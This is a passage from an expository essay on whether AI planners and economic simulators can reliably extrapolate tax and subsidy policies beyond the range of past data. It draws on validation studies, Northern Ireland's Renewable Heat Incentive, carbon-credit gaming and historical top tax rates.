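The paper appeared in October 2026 without results for learned policies, and the cells for them still contain "TBD". Its contribution so far is a test design that goes further than the sensitivity test of Trott and colleagues. Dubey and colleagues plan to train the language model on some simulators and test it on others whose equations differ in form and not only in strength. They will compare every action with a copy of the same economy in which the planner does nothing. They are also holding back two outside sources, a set of pandemic scenarios and the record of surprises in European Central Bank policy, until they have settled on a model. They will report results for each simulator, along with the worst case, because an average could hide disagreement between simulators.

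If a learned policy does well in one simulator and badly in another, that is a clear warning. Good results in all six would be weaker evidence, because the simulators share assumptions and one is an extended version of another. Dubey and colleagues expect that training on several simulators will help in an unfamiliar one but "cannot remove model misspecification".

They report results for actions they picked by hand. The score is a loss that sums squared distances from targets such as stable inflation and output over a short horizon, so lower is better. In a simulated recession, a small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. In stagflation, which combines high inflation with weak output, a small increase lowered the loss from 334 to 333 with extra weight on inflation. A larger increase under the standard weights raised the loss from 369 to 378.

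Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon, since policy takes several quarters to work. A planner trained on such a score could learn that doing nothing is safest, and so stay close to familiar policies for a bad reason. A policy that remains inside the calibrated range therefore isn't necessarily well chosen.

### Collecting human data under the learned rule

None of these studies observed people living under the policy that the planner chose, but researchers can do that in a small experiment. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) used an online investment game in which groups of four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players.

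The researchers worked in a loop:

1. They recorded how people played under a range of rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people.
3. A planner searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the imitators.
4. New groups of people played under the learned rule and under a rival rule, then voted between them.
5. The new games joined the data, and the researchers repeated the training.

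The learned rule won majorities against the rivals, which included an equal split of the fund and a rule that returned to each player the proceeds of their own contribution. It compensated players who had started with less and gave little to those who contributed little of what they had.

For extrapolation, the fourth and fifth steps matter most. Once people have played under the learned rule, that rule lies inside the calibrated range, and researchers can see any errors in the imitators before the next search. The planner may then leave the range again, but the researchers collect new data there too. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024), Koster and a partly different team applied a similar method to a shared resource that runs out if players return too little of what they receive. Real players again did better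 under the learned rule than under the baseline rules. The researchers also studied what the planner did and wrote a simpler rule that performed about as well and was more popular.

A government can copy only part of this approach. The games are short and the stakes small, whereas a government cannot run a national tax for a decade just to collect data for the next search. The players were also responding to the current rule and had little reason to influence the next one. Rawat cites a 2025 review by Tacchetti and colleagues, which warns that models built by imitating people are not robust when people expect to be modelled and act strategically. For example, taxpayers who know that this year's reported incomes will determine next year's rates have a reason to report less.

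## Whether behavioural theory justifies extrapolation

The best defence of extrapolation is that a structural model works out people's choices from their preferences and budgets, whereas the three response curves link income directly to the tax rate. If the estimated preferences are right and don't change with the tax, the model can predict choices at an untried rate by changing only the budget.

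### How a wage can stand in for a tax

The worker in the first section earns 20 an hour, keeps 11 of it under a 45 percent tax, and would keep 4 under an 80 percent tax. Nobody in the data pays 80 percent, but a worker who earns 7.27 an hour and pays 45 percent also keeps 4. If workers care only about their take-home pay, the low-paid worker's hours show how the better-paid one would respond to the higher tax.

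This would settle the three-curve example. When the take-home wage falls from 11 to 4, hours fall by 13 percent on the fading curve, 22 percent on the constant curve, 40 percent on the growing curve and 67 percent on the fourth. An ordinary survey of low-paid workers could distinguish between these predictions. The theory can also be tested inside the calibrated range. It predicts that a worker who earns 14.67 and pays 25 percent tax will work the same hours as one who earns 20 and pays 45 percent, because both keep 11.

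The weak point is the assumption that low-paid and well-paid people differ only in their wage. They may also differ in how much they like their work or how easily they can disguise income.

### Structural relative to what

Jacob Marschak's essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953) considers what a monopolist must know to choose its most profitable output when the government taxes its product. If the tax stays the same, past records of output and profit are enough. If the tax rises by 2 per unit, theory implies that profit at each output will fall by 2 times the number of units, so the firm can correct its old records and find the new maximum. It needs no separate estimates of demand or cost in either case. How much an analyst must know about the economic structure therefore depends on the change being analysed.

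Leonid Hurwicz turned this into a definition in 1962. A relation is structural with respect to a class of changes if it stays the same when any of those changes occurs. On this definition it makes no sense to call a parameter structural without saying which changes one has in mind.For the constant curve's elasticity of 0.25 to be structural with respect to a move to an 80 percent tax, at least these things must stay fixed:

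- The burden of work must follow the same formula at much shorter hours. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of 5 in the worker's utility function. If the untaxed worker chooses 42 hours, hours fall from 39 to 36 across the calibrated range, and an 80 percent tax takes them to 28.
- Workers must treat a unit lost to tax exactly like a unit of lower pay, whatever they think of the tax or of how the government spends it.
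- Wages before tax must not move when everybody works less.
- People must have the same options as before, and must use them for the same reasons.
- People must expect the tax to last about as long as they expected past taxes to last, which was Lucas's point about the investment credit.

Data from 25 to 45 percent can support each condition for changes of that size. Economists have tested whether the conditions hold further out by fitting a model to data that exclude some of the policies, then predicting what happened under those policies.

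Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, point out that such holdout tests are suboptimal from a Bayesian point of view, since a researcher who uses all the data learns more. They justify withholding data as protection against the temptation to data-mine, because researchers who revise a model until it fits can no longer treat the fit as evidence.

### A school subsidy that nobody had received

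In the late 1990s, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. Officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to a comparison group. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, asked whether a model could predict the programme's effect using data from families who had never received the payments.

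School was free, so the data contained no variation in its price. But a family that sends a child to school gives up the wage the child could earn, and those wages did vary. In a simplified version of the model, a family with one child chooses between school and work, and

probability of school = 1 − Φ((w − α) / σ)

Here w is the child's wage, α is the average value of schooling to families in money terms, σ is the spread of that value across families, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By Marschak's subtraction, applied to families, a subsidy of b changes w to w − b. The subsidy therefore has the same effect as a wage lower by b, and researchers who know α and σ can predict that effect.

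The full model follows a couple from marriage and includes decisions about having children and about which children study, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin fitted it on landless families, using the comparison villages in 1997 and 1998 and the subsidy villages in 1997, before any payments. They then predicted the effect of a large subsidy. A family received 210 pesos a month for a girl in the first year of secondary school, which over ten months is roughly three quarters of the average yearly wage that the model implies girls could earn.

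The table compares predictions with results for three groups of families in the subsidy villages in 1998. The experiment gives three estimates of each effect, depending on which villages and years one compares. The predicted effect is simulated attendance with the subsidy minus real attendance without it.

| Children | Attendance with subsidy, predicted | Actual | Effect in points, predicted | Effect in points, experiment |
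|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.9% | 74.4% | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys 12–15 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls 13–15, behind in school, sixth grade done | 58.7% | 51.5% | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys 13–15, behind in school, sixth grade done | 66.7% | 58.3% | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

The model succeeds for girls, but its near-perfect prediction of boys' attendance is partly luck. It put boys' attendance in the comparison villages in 1998 at 68.8 percent, when the actual figure was 72.5 percent. Todd and Wolpin's simulations with and without the subsidy gave an effect of 11 to 12 points, which was too large, so the two errors roughly cancelled. Sampling error may explain some of the overestimate, since the experiment found larger effects for boys once landowning families were included. The last two rows are based on only 66 girls and 96 boys.

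The prediction is possible because the model treats a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, an assumption that could not be tested this way. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2009) used the experimental data to estimate its model. Todd and Wolpin note that an earlier version of that work could therefore let the two kinds of money have different effects, but the same data can then no longer serve as an independent check.

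Todd and Wolpin also looked for a better subsidy. One that pays only from sixth grade upwards, at 1.43 times the original rates, costs about the same per family, and the model predicts a gain in average schooling about 25 percent larger. A planner automates this search, which here moves money towards older children. The model overstated attendance most for older children who had finished sixth grade and fallen behind, so some of the extra predicted gain may come from the same error. The experiment tested only the original schedule.

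### Leaving out the least generous state

Experiments like Mexico's are rare. Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, proposed creating a similar test from ordinary data by withholding data on the people who live under the most different policy. They modelled the decisions American women make every six months about school, work, marriage, pregnancy and welfare. They fitted the model on five states and held out Texas, which paid lower welfare benefits than the others in every year. From 1967 to 1990, a mother with one child and no earnings received an average of 377 dollars a month in Texas, in constant dollars, compared with averages of 480 to 654 in the other five states.

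For comparison they fitted four logit models, which are flexible statistical formulas that estimate the probability of each choice from a woman's circumstances, without modelling what she is trying to achieve. As in the three-curve problem, all the models fitted the five states about equally well, but their forecasts for Texas varied widely. One logit model overpredicted welfare receipt, with a typical error of more than 80 percentage points.

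The structural model's forecasts for Texas were acceptable, but a logit model with a separate constant for each state forecast best. The logit model had some advantage because Keane and Wolpin estimated its Texas constant from Texas data.

They preferred the structural model because of a further simulation that gave the other five states Texas's lower benefits. The logit model that had forecast Texas best predicted that this would increase welfare receipt and reduce work. Another logit model predicted that welfare receipt among white women in their late twenties would fall by 3.8 points but employment would rise by 12.2 points, which is hard to believe when so few women left welfare. In the structural model, the largest fall in welfare receipt was about 5 points, among Hispanic women in their early twenties, and employment rose by 3 points.

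These results are more sensible, but nobody observed what would have happened. Keane and Wolpin judged the simulations by their prior expectations, such as that employment shouldn't rise by more than welfare falls. Those expectations come from much the same economic theory as the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct forecast. The exercise does show that the model that predicts best in a holdout can still predict the effect of a policy change poorly.

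### From a small experiment to a whole labour market

A model can pass a test and then be used to answer a different question. In Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which ran in British Columbia and New Brunswick from 1992 to 1999, people who had been on welfare for a year could receive an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found work and left welfare within the next twelve months. Lise, Seitz and Smith (2003), in *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs*, calibrated a model of job search on public data and on the experiment's control group, who were not offered the supplement, and then simulated the offer. The simulated rates of moving from welfare to work matched those of the real participants over the following 36 months. They describe this as an informal test.

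They next simulated the supplement as a policy open to everyone on welfare. In this simulation, participants compete with other unemployed people for jobs, accept lower starting wages because the supplement makes up the difference, and have a reason to stay on welfare long enough to qualify. In New Brunswick, the net gain to society shrank to about a tenth of the estimate that ignored these effects, and in British Columbia it became a net cost.

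The supplement was the same in both simulations, and only the number of people who could claim it changed. The experiment was too small to move wages or crowd out many other workers, so its results could not confirm how the model handles those effects. A familiar setting can thus lead to new conditions. Todd and Wolpin's study has the same gap. When they assumed that child wages would rise by 25 percent as children left work for school, the gain in schooling fell to 85 percent of its original size for girls and 69 percent for boys.

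### Economic models against machine learning

Each of these tests concerns one policy, so none of them shows how often theory transfers well. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured this across many groups of experimental subjects who had stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a given lottery. They fitted each model on some groups and used it to predict the answers of another. They then divided its error by the smallest error that any of the compared methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best of those methods.

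Two machine-learning methods slightly outperformed the economic models within most groups, but the economic models did better across groups. In the May 2023 revision, the across-group scores (higher is worse) of cumulative prospect theory, an economic model in which people systematically misjudge probabilities, ranged from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th. Those of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, ranged from 1.02 to 6.42.

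When all the groups had faced the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well. The machine-learning methods fell behind mainly when the lotteries changed. A new policy is more like a new set of lotteries than a new set of people, so this result favours theory for predicting a new policy's effects.

The main guarantee assumes that the new group is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues relax this by allowing a different pool, but the draw must still be random, and a planner doesn't pick policies at random. An error 2.6 times the best achievable one is still large.

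### How far the successes reach

The holdouts were mostly modest in size. Texas paid 21 percent less than the next least generous state. In the tax example, by contrast, the share of income that people keep falls by 27 percent across the calibrated range, from 75 to 55 cents on the dollar. It falls by another 64 percent, to 20 cents, if the planner raises the tax from 45 to 80 percent.

Mexico is the most impressive case, because the programme was entirely new and paid participating families about a quarter of their income on average. It is also the case in which theory made the new policy equivalent to a lower child wage, which was already in the data. When a researcher has checked such an equivalence inside the calibrated range, there is a good argument for extrapolating some distance beyond that range.

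The Mexican comparison is also limited in time, since it covered only one school year. When Todd and Wolpin simulated families from marriage onwards, without the subsidy and without using the families' actual later choices, predicted attendance among 12- to 15-year-olds was 6 to 10 percentage points too low. That error is as large as most of the effects they wanted to predict.

In all three studies, people chose among options that were already common in the data, such as school or a job, and welfare or work. The tests therefore provide no evidence about responses, such as emigration, that may become common only at extreme rates.

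## Responses that appear only under extreme taxes or subsidies

Setting up a company to receive one's salary costs money, moving abroad costs much more, and heating an empty shed normally wastes fuel. In years with mild policies, people know they could do these things, but hardly anyone does. Records from such years look the same as they would if nobody could do them, so a simulator fitted to the records either omits these responses or gives them whatever cost the modeller guesses.

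### A response with a fixed cost

Suppose a taxpayer earns 100 and could move half of it into a form of income that the government taxes at only 20 percent. The arrangement costs a fixed amount F each year in fees and paperwork. If τ is the ordinary tax rate, then

gain from the arrangement = 50 × (τ − 0.20)

and the taxpayer uses it only when the gain exceeds F. With F = 20, this happens when τ rises above 0.20 + 20/50, or 60 percent. The table assumes that the taxpayer works the same amount at every rate.

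| Tax rate | Gain from the arrangement | Taxpayer uses it | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | no | 25 |
| 45% | 12.5 | no | 45 |
| 59% | 19.5 | no | 59 |
| 61% | 20.5 | yes | 40.5 |
| 80% | 30 | yes | 50 |

Revenue falls by almost a third when the rate rises from 59 to 61 percent. A planner whose simulator lacks the arrangement would expect an 80 percent tax to raise 80, but the government would collect 50.

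If the data cover rates from 25 to 45 percent, they show only that a tax saving of 12.5 wasn't enough to make the taxpayer use the arrangement, so F must be at least 12.5. Every larger value fits the data equally well. If F is 13, the taxpayer starts to use the arrangement at 46 percent, and if F is 40 or more, the taxpayer never uses it. A Bayesian would rule out values below 12.5 and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged.

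This problem is worse than the one in the three-curve example. Those curves differ by a fraction of a percent inside the calibrated range, so a large enough dataset could in principle tell them apart. A response that appears only under extreme taxes or subsidies makes no difference inside that range, so no amount of further data from the same range helps.

In reality F differs between people, so some may start using the arrangement at lower tax rates than others. If F is spread evenly between 10 and 30, nobody uses the arrangement at a 40 percent tax, one taxpayer in eight uses it at 45 percent, half do at 60 percent, and everyone does at 80 percent. A careful researcher might notice the one in eight, but the same data would appear if one taxpayer in eight had a cheap accountant and nobody else would ever use the arrangement. The researcher would therefore learn that the response exists,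 but not how fast it will grow.

F can also depend on the policy. Suppose an adviser spends 1,000 a year to maintain an arrangement that any number of clients can use. The adviser must charge each client 20 if there are 50 clients, but only 5 if there are 200. If a high tax raises the number of clients from 50 to 200, the fee falls to 5 and the arrangement pays at any tax rate above 30 percent. People would then keep using it even after the government returned the tax to 45 percent. The old data would no longer describe behaviour at 45 percent, even though they cover that rate.

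### When spending becomes profitable

Subsidies can produce a more abrupt change. If a unit of something costs c and the government pays s towards it, the buyer pays c − s. While s is less than c, the buyer wants only units that are worth at least c − s. Once s exceeds c, the buyer profits from every unit, even those that are of no use to anyone. The buyer then stops only at a physical limit, at a limit in the rules, or when getting rid of the surplus is more trouble than the profit is worth.

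A demand curve fitted to smaller subsidies contains no such jump. If it has a constant elasticity, the predicted quantity grows without limit as s approaches c, and the formula is undefined for s above c. A straight-line demand curve continues through a price of zero and predicts only a small further increase in quantity.

### Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive

In November 2012, Northern Ireland's government began paying businesses for heat from renewable sources, mostly boilers that burn wood pellets, and promised the payments for 20 years. *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry* into the scheme (Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean, 2020) describes how it went wrong. The tariff for medium-sized boilers was 5.9 pence per kilowatt-hour of heat. One page away from that figure, the consultants who designed the tariff listed a lower price for pellets, 4.39 pence per kilowatt-hour.

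The profit was smaller than those two figures suggest, because a boiler doesn't turn all of its fuel into useful heat. A senior official told the inquiry that allowing for this raised the fuel cost to 5.2 pence. Producing heat therefore became profitable once the tariff rose above about 5.2 pence, and the real tariff was 0.7 pence higher.

Suppose a farm with a 99-kilowatt boiler needs heat for 17 percent of the hours in a year, the share the consultants assumed. If the farmer leaves the boiler on for the remaining hours, it produces about 720,000 more kilowatt-hours. At a profit of 0.7 pence each, they earn roughly £5,000 a year, ignoring wear and labour. With a tariff of 5.3 pence, the same waste would earn only £720, and many farmers might not think that worth the trouble. A fixed cost can therefore delay the response until the tariff is somewhat above the level at which wasting heat becomes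 profitable.

Suppose researchers had observed farms under smaller subsidies, and a subsidy of 3 pence had cut the net cost of heat from 5.2 to 2.2 pence and raised heat use from 100 to 110 units. A straight line through those points predicts about 120 units at a subsidy of 5.9 pence, but the boiler could produce almost 590.

The consultants had considered this danger. The equivalent scheme in Britain used "tiering", which paid owners the full rate only for the first 15 percent of the hours in a year (1,314 hours) and a lower rate after that. In 2011 the consultants reported that Northern Ireland didn't need tiering because its tariffs were lower than the cost of fuel. In February 2012 they changed the boiler size bands and recommended the higher tariff, but did not reconsider tiering for these boilers. Coghlin and colleagues found that the consultants' own spreadsheet automatically flagged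 the problem and calculated a possible tiered tariff. Nobody acted on it, and the consultants did not give the revised model to the government. A month later, officials assured the minister that the subsidy was below the fuel cost in every case, which was no longer true.

The scheme also had no control on its total cost. Britain could lower its rates as demand rose, and between 2012 and 2016 they fell by half, while those in Northern Ireland increased. Officials never carried out a planned review. The department chose the open-ended subsidy even though the consultants had calculated that a competition for grants, which would have had a fixed budget, would produce more heat for less money.

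According to Coghlin and colleagues, businesses in the market discovered the flaw within a few weeks, whereas officials said they hadn't properly understood it until an audit in July 2016. Yet the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* (2022) describes slow initial uptake and spending below budget. By mid-2015 the opportunity was widely known and applications rose sharply, then surged again before tiering took effect for new applicants that November. The government closed the scheme to new applicants in February 2016. The auditors put the likely cost to Northern Ireland's own budget at about £140 million over five years.

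Learning about an opportunity is also a kind of fixed cost, and each new participant lowers it for the neighbours. A modeller who recalibrated a simulator on this scheme's first two years, when the flawed tariff was already in place, would probably have predicted that the scheme would stay cheap. Even data collected under the policy being simulated can lead to wrong predictions if people are still responding to it.

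The amount of heat wasted is uncertain. Tariff cuts from 2017 onwards removed the reward for running a boiler beyond 1,314 hours, and the inquiry reports that heat production then fell by 44 percent. The Audit Office compared early 2017 with early 2021 and found a fall of about 36 percent. Neither figure measures waste, because winters differ and some users who needed the heat may have economised or gone back to another fuel. Poultry farms, for example, needed heat for far more than 17 percent of the year and could profit heavily without wasting any. A government economist calculated in 2016 that a boiler running half the time would earn a return of 73 percent, compared with 12 percent under the original assumption.

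A model in which farmers choose their boilers' hours, given the price of fuel and the tariff, would have shown boilers running day and night on the first run. A response curve fitted to milder subsidies would have missed this, and so would a model that fixed the hours at 17 percent, because such a model can calculate a farmer's profit but not the farmer's reaction to it. The model with a choice of hours needs only the two prices, not data from extreme subsidies, but those prices are not enough to predict how many real farmers would behave like the simulated ones.

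An employee of Ofgem, the energy regulator that administered both schemes, reached the same conclusion without a simulator. In an internal email in July 2012, he wrote that British boiler owners past the threshold often paid more for fuel than they received, so they ran their boilers only if the heat had a real value. He warned that removing the tiers would make abuse and waste more likely, but nobody passed this on to the department in Northern Ireland.

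Tiering didn't stop owners in Britain from seeking extra profit, either. Coghlin and colleagues describe a 2013 auditors' presentation with an example of an owner who had designed several separate heating systems for the same space to collect more subsidy. People in the industry reported that nothing seemed to prevent owners from buying oversized boilers, which produce more heat before the lower rate begins. A simulation in which farmers can choose how many hours to run their boilers, but not the number or size of the boilers, would miss both responses and make tiering look completely effective.

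### Renovations and waste gas

Italy's Superbonus, introduced in 2020, gave owners who renovated their homes to save energy a tax credit of 110 percent of the cost. Officials forecast that the programme would cost 35 billion euros, but it cost more than 120 billion.

A credit of 110 percent turns the owner's cost into a gain, both for the renovation itself and for any overcharge. With a credit of 65 percent, an owner who accepts a bill that is 1,000 euros too high loses 350 euros and so has a reason to argue. With 110 percent, the same owner gains 100 euros. Credits below 100 percent weaken the reason to argue but never reverse it, so data from such credits would show builders facing at least some resistance to high prices.

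The overrun doesn't show how much this mattered, because additional renovations, higher prices and credits for work that owners would have paid for anyway all add to the same total. Each calls for a different correction to a simulator. If most of the extra cost came from additional renovations, the demand curve was wrong. If it came from higher prices, the modeller probably left out the bargaining, and a better estimate of demand would have removed only part of the error.

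Chemical factories provide clear evidence that a payment can make people produce something useless. HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could sell carbon credits for burning the gas. They earned about 12,000 credits for each ton burned, according to Inside Climate News' *China, India Emissions Pledges May Not Be Reducing Potent Pollutants, Study Shows*. Burning the gas cost much less than the credits sold for, so factories made more refrigerant than they needed to have more waste to destroy.

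EIA, an environmental campaign group, reported that many factories produced exactly the amounts of refrigerant and waste gas that qualified for credits. Two produced waste gas at a lower rate when they couldn't claim credits and raised the rate again when they could. Another stopped making the refrigerant until it could claim credits again. EIA has a reason to stress such cases, but the programme's technical panel later confirmed the specific concerns that had prompted a request to revise the rules.

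Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found a similar pattern in Russia. Two plants sharply increased their output of HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another greenhouse gas, after they began to earn carbon credits in 2008, without a matching increase in useful products (Scientific American, *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*). At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of the amount of useful SF6 before the credits to 16.9 percent from 2008 to 2010.

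This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the fall in heat output in Northern Ireland. A change in demand for refrigerant would hardly explain why waste grew so much faster than refrigerant output, or why it rose and fell with eligibility, though it could explain a rise in waste alone. The match with the creditable amounts also suggests that producers can treat a cap on payments as a production target.

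A simulator fitted to earlier data would have had little chance of predicting this response. Before the credits, factories had no reason to produce extra waste, so a modeller could reasonably have assumed that chemistry fixed the waste rate at 2 percent. In Northern Ireland, anyone who compared the tariff with the fuel price could see that waste would pay. The same kind of comparison shows that waste paid at the chemical plants, but a modeller would also have had to learn from engineers that operators could raise the waste rate to more than eight times its old level.

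### Learning agents and the actions they have

Learning agents are appealing partly because they can find profitable responses by trial and error, so the modeller doesn't have to think of every response in advance. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues observed that agents with high incomes learned, without a programmed rule for avoiding tax, to shift work between tax years so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates.

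Shifting income between years lowers an agent's total tax only under some schedules. Suppose the first 100 coins of a year's income are taxed at 50 percent and anything above that at 10 percent. An agent who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100, while an agent who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60. Under a progressive schedule, with 10 percent on the first 100 coins and 50 percent above, the steady earner pays 20 and the other pays 60. Consistent with this, agents in the simulation shifted income under the learned schedule, which taxed middle incomes heavily and the bracket above them lightly, but not under the progressive US federal rates.

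Data from a country with a progressive tax would therefore not include this response, and a simulator with a fixed response curve would miss it. The learning agents found it, which is an advantage over such curves.

But the agents could find this strategy because the simulator already allowed it. Agents act 100 times in each tax year and are taxed once a year, so an agent can work hard in one year and rest in the next. In the first version of the study, Zheng and colleagues list four types of action that require labour: moving around the map, gathering materials, trading and building. Agents can only discover strategies made up of actions in the code, so they cannot hire an accountant or move to an untaxed country. A builder also cannot arrange to be paid partly in a form that escapes tax, because the coins for houses come from an outside market that the simulation doesn't model.

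Replacing the agents with language models doesn't remove this limit. A simulated entrepreneur in *LLM Economist* might write that it would rather emigrate, but it can affect the simulated economy only through the number of hours it works.

A modeller can add emigration to the list of actions, but must then choose what it costs the agents, just as Zheng and colleagues chose the labour cost of every action in their game. If hardly anyone has emigrated under the taxes in the data, the data give only a lower limit on that cost, as with F in the first example. The chosen cost then determines the tax rate at which the agents emigrate.

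An agent's response to an extreme tax also depends on the rates it trained under. If it trains only at rates of 25 to 45 percent, where an arrangement costs 20 and saves at most 12.5 in tax, it learns that the arrangement always loses money. It may then keep ignoring the arrangement at 80 percent, where the saving is 30.

Modellers can find missing actions more easily by asking the people who would profit from them. In Northern Ireland, businesses in the market saw the flaw within weeks, and Ofgem employees had seen the risk before the scheme opened. Before adopting an optimized policy, a government could pay tax advisers, boiler installers or plant engineers to look for ways to profit from it, and the modeller could add what they find to the simulator. These specialists could also roughly estimate the cost of each arrangement, which is a better basis for F than a guess, although the cost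 may fall once many people want the arrangement.

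## Past episodes of extreme tax and benefit rates

Governments have sometimes imposed the kind of rates that an unrestricted planner recommends. The top US income tax rate reached 92 percent in 1952, and Britain taxed some investment income at 98 percent in the 1970s. These rates are far outside the range of recent data, so how people behaved under them is a natural check on a simulator's extrapolations.

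### Five American reforms

In *Evidence on the High-Income Laffer Curve from Six Decades of Tax Reform*, Goolsbee (1999) estimated the elasticity of taxable income from five US tax changes between 1924 and 1964. For these years the tax authority had published only the number of returns and the total income in each income class, so he compared people by income rank instead of following individual taxpayers. For example, 17,000 returns reported more than $1 million in 1985, and 58,000 did in 1989. To estimate the average income of the top 17,000 in 1989, he fitted a Pareto distribution, a formula that describes high incomes well, to that year's figures. The estimate was about $4.1 million, up from $2.4 million in 1985. This method assumes that the same people stayed at the top, which is only roughly true.

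He then checked whether incomes grew faster in groups whose share kept after tax had risen more. From 1948 to 1952, the log of average income rose by 0.007 among people with more than $500,000 and by 0.069 among those with $50,000 to $100,000. The log of the share kept fell by 0.850 and 0.351. Comparing the two groups gives

e = (0.007 − 0.069) / (−0.850 + 0.351) = 0.12

Goolsbee's preferred estimates come from a regression that uses all income classes. When he applied the method to the 1986 tax cut, it gave an elasticity of about 1, close to the results of studies that had followed individual taxpayers.

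Goolsbee's figures also allow a test of extrapolation. Suppose a modeller had calibrated a simulator on the tax cuts of 1924–25, which gave an elasticity of 0.59, and used it to predict every later reform. The last two columns show the change in the top group's income relative to the lowest of the three groups he compared.

| Reform | Top rate | Returns in top group | Estimated elasticity | Relative income change, predicted with 0.59 | Actual |
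|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–25 | 58% to 25% | 4,031 | 0.59 | +35% | +43% |
| 1932 | 25% to 63% | 3,184 | 0.23 | −29% | −16% |
| 1935 | 63% to 79% | 1,907 | −0.55 | −11% | +9% |
| 1950–51 | 82% to 92% | 564 | 0.16 | −26% | −6% |
| 1964 | 91% to 70% | 1,146 | 0.02 | +84% | −7% |

The modeller would have overstated the response to all four later reforms, and in two of them incomes moved in the opposite direction. An elasticity of 1, as in the 1980s, would have been less accurate still, since it implies that the 1964 cut would nearly triple the top group's relative income.

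Models can also predict too small a change in incomes. A modeller who had calibrated on the 1964 reform would have expected the 1986 tax cut to raise the incomes of people above $500,000 by less than 1 percent relative to those of people between $30,000 and $100,000, but the actual figure was 25 percent. Goolsbee suspects that much of this increase came from a general rise in inequality that happened to coincide with the tax cut. If so, economists who relied on data from the 1980s misjudged behaviour even inside the calibrated range.

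Similar problems affect the older estimates. When Roosevelt's government raised rates in 1935, it also pursued tax evaders more aggressively, which may have increased reported incomes. The corporate tax rate also rose from 13.75 to 19 percent, so some owners may have moved income out of their companies and onto their personal returns. The negative elasticity for 1935 therefore doesn't show that the rich work harder when they are taxed more.

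Romer and Romer (2014), in *The Incentive Effects of Marginal Tax Rates*, studied the period between the world wars in more detail, using small slices of the income distribution and the many rate changes of those years. They found that higher rates reduced taxable income, but the effect was economically small. The estimated elasticity of about 0.2 was precise and changed little between specifications. They also found suggestive evidence that cuts in marginal rates encouraged people to start businesses.

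That last result bears on an objection from Reynolds (2021) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that even if a very high top rate maximized revenue in the short run, it would weaken incentives that help the economy and the tax base grow in the long run. Goolsbee's study can't settle this, since he looked only at fairly short-run responses and left out effects on the choice of occupation or the age of retirement. When a simulated planner keeps a tax for decades, its effects depend on those omitted responses.

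### Statutory and effective rates

A statutory rate is the percentage set in tax law. The effective rate is the share of income that the tax takes after accounting for exemptions, deductions and other taxes. A simulator that treats a 92 percent statutory rate as a 92 percent tax on every extra dollar misrepresents the episode.

Few people faced the highest statutory rates. The top US rate of 77 percent in 1918 applied to income above $1 million, and 67 people were in that bracket. In 1952, people in the 92 percent bracket kept 8 cents of an extra dollar of salary or taxable interest, but about 74 cents of an extra dollar of long-term capital gains, which were taxed at a maximum of about 26 percent. Interest on municipal bonds was exempt. Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary who led the tax cuts of the 1920s, had complained that high rates pushed the rich into these bonds.

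The low elasticities after the war may have another explanation. By 1948 the top rate had been above 80 percent for several years, and people who could easily shelter their income had probably already done so. A further rise to 92 percent would then change little. An elasticity measured between 82 and 92 percent therefore leaves out this earlier sheltering, which a planner would trigger by raising a country's rate from 45 to 80 percent. The 1932 reform is a better guide to such a move because it took the top rate from 25 to 63 percent in a few years. The elasticity was still modest, at 0.23, although the Depression makes the estimate hard to interpret.

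Britain's highest rates also fell unevenly on different kinds of income. In 1974 the government raised the top rate on earnings to 83 percent, and a 15 percent surcharge brought the top rate on investment income to 98 percent. Capital gains were taxed at 30 percent. A wealthy investor therefore kept 2 pence of an extra pound of dividends but 70 pence of an extra pound of gains, and so had a strong reason to relabel dividends as gains. Inflation could push the effective rate above the statutory rate. If savings pay 12 percent while prices rise by 8 percent, the real return is about 4 percent, and a 98 percent tax on the full 12 percent takes almost three times that.

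The British government cut the top rate on earnings from 83 percent to 60 percent in 1979 and to 40 percent in 1988, and abolished the investment income surcharge in 1984. Mike Brewer, Emmanuel Saez and Andrew Shephard compared the income share of Britain's top 1 percent with that group's marginal tax rate over four decades and estimated an elasticity of about 0.46. But the 83 percent rate began at several times a typical salary, so most of the top 1 percent never paid it, and the estimate describes a much wider group than those who did. It also doesn't distinguish between income from extra work and income that people had previously disguised.

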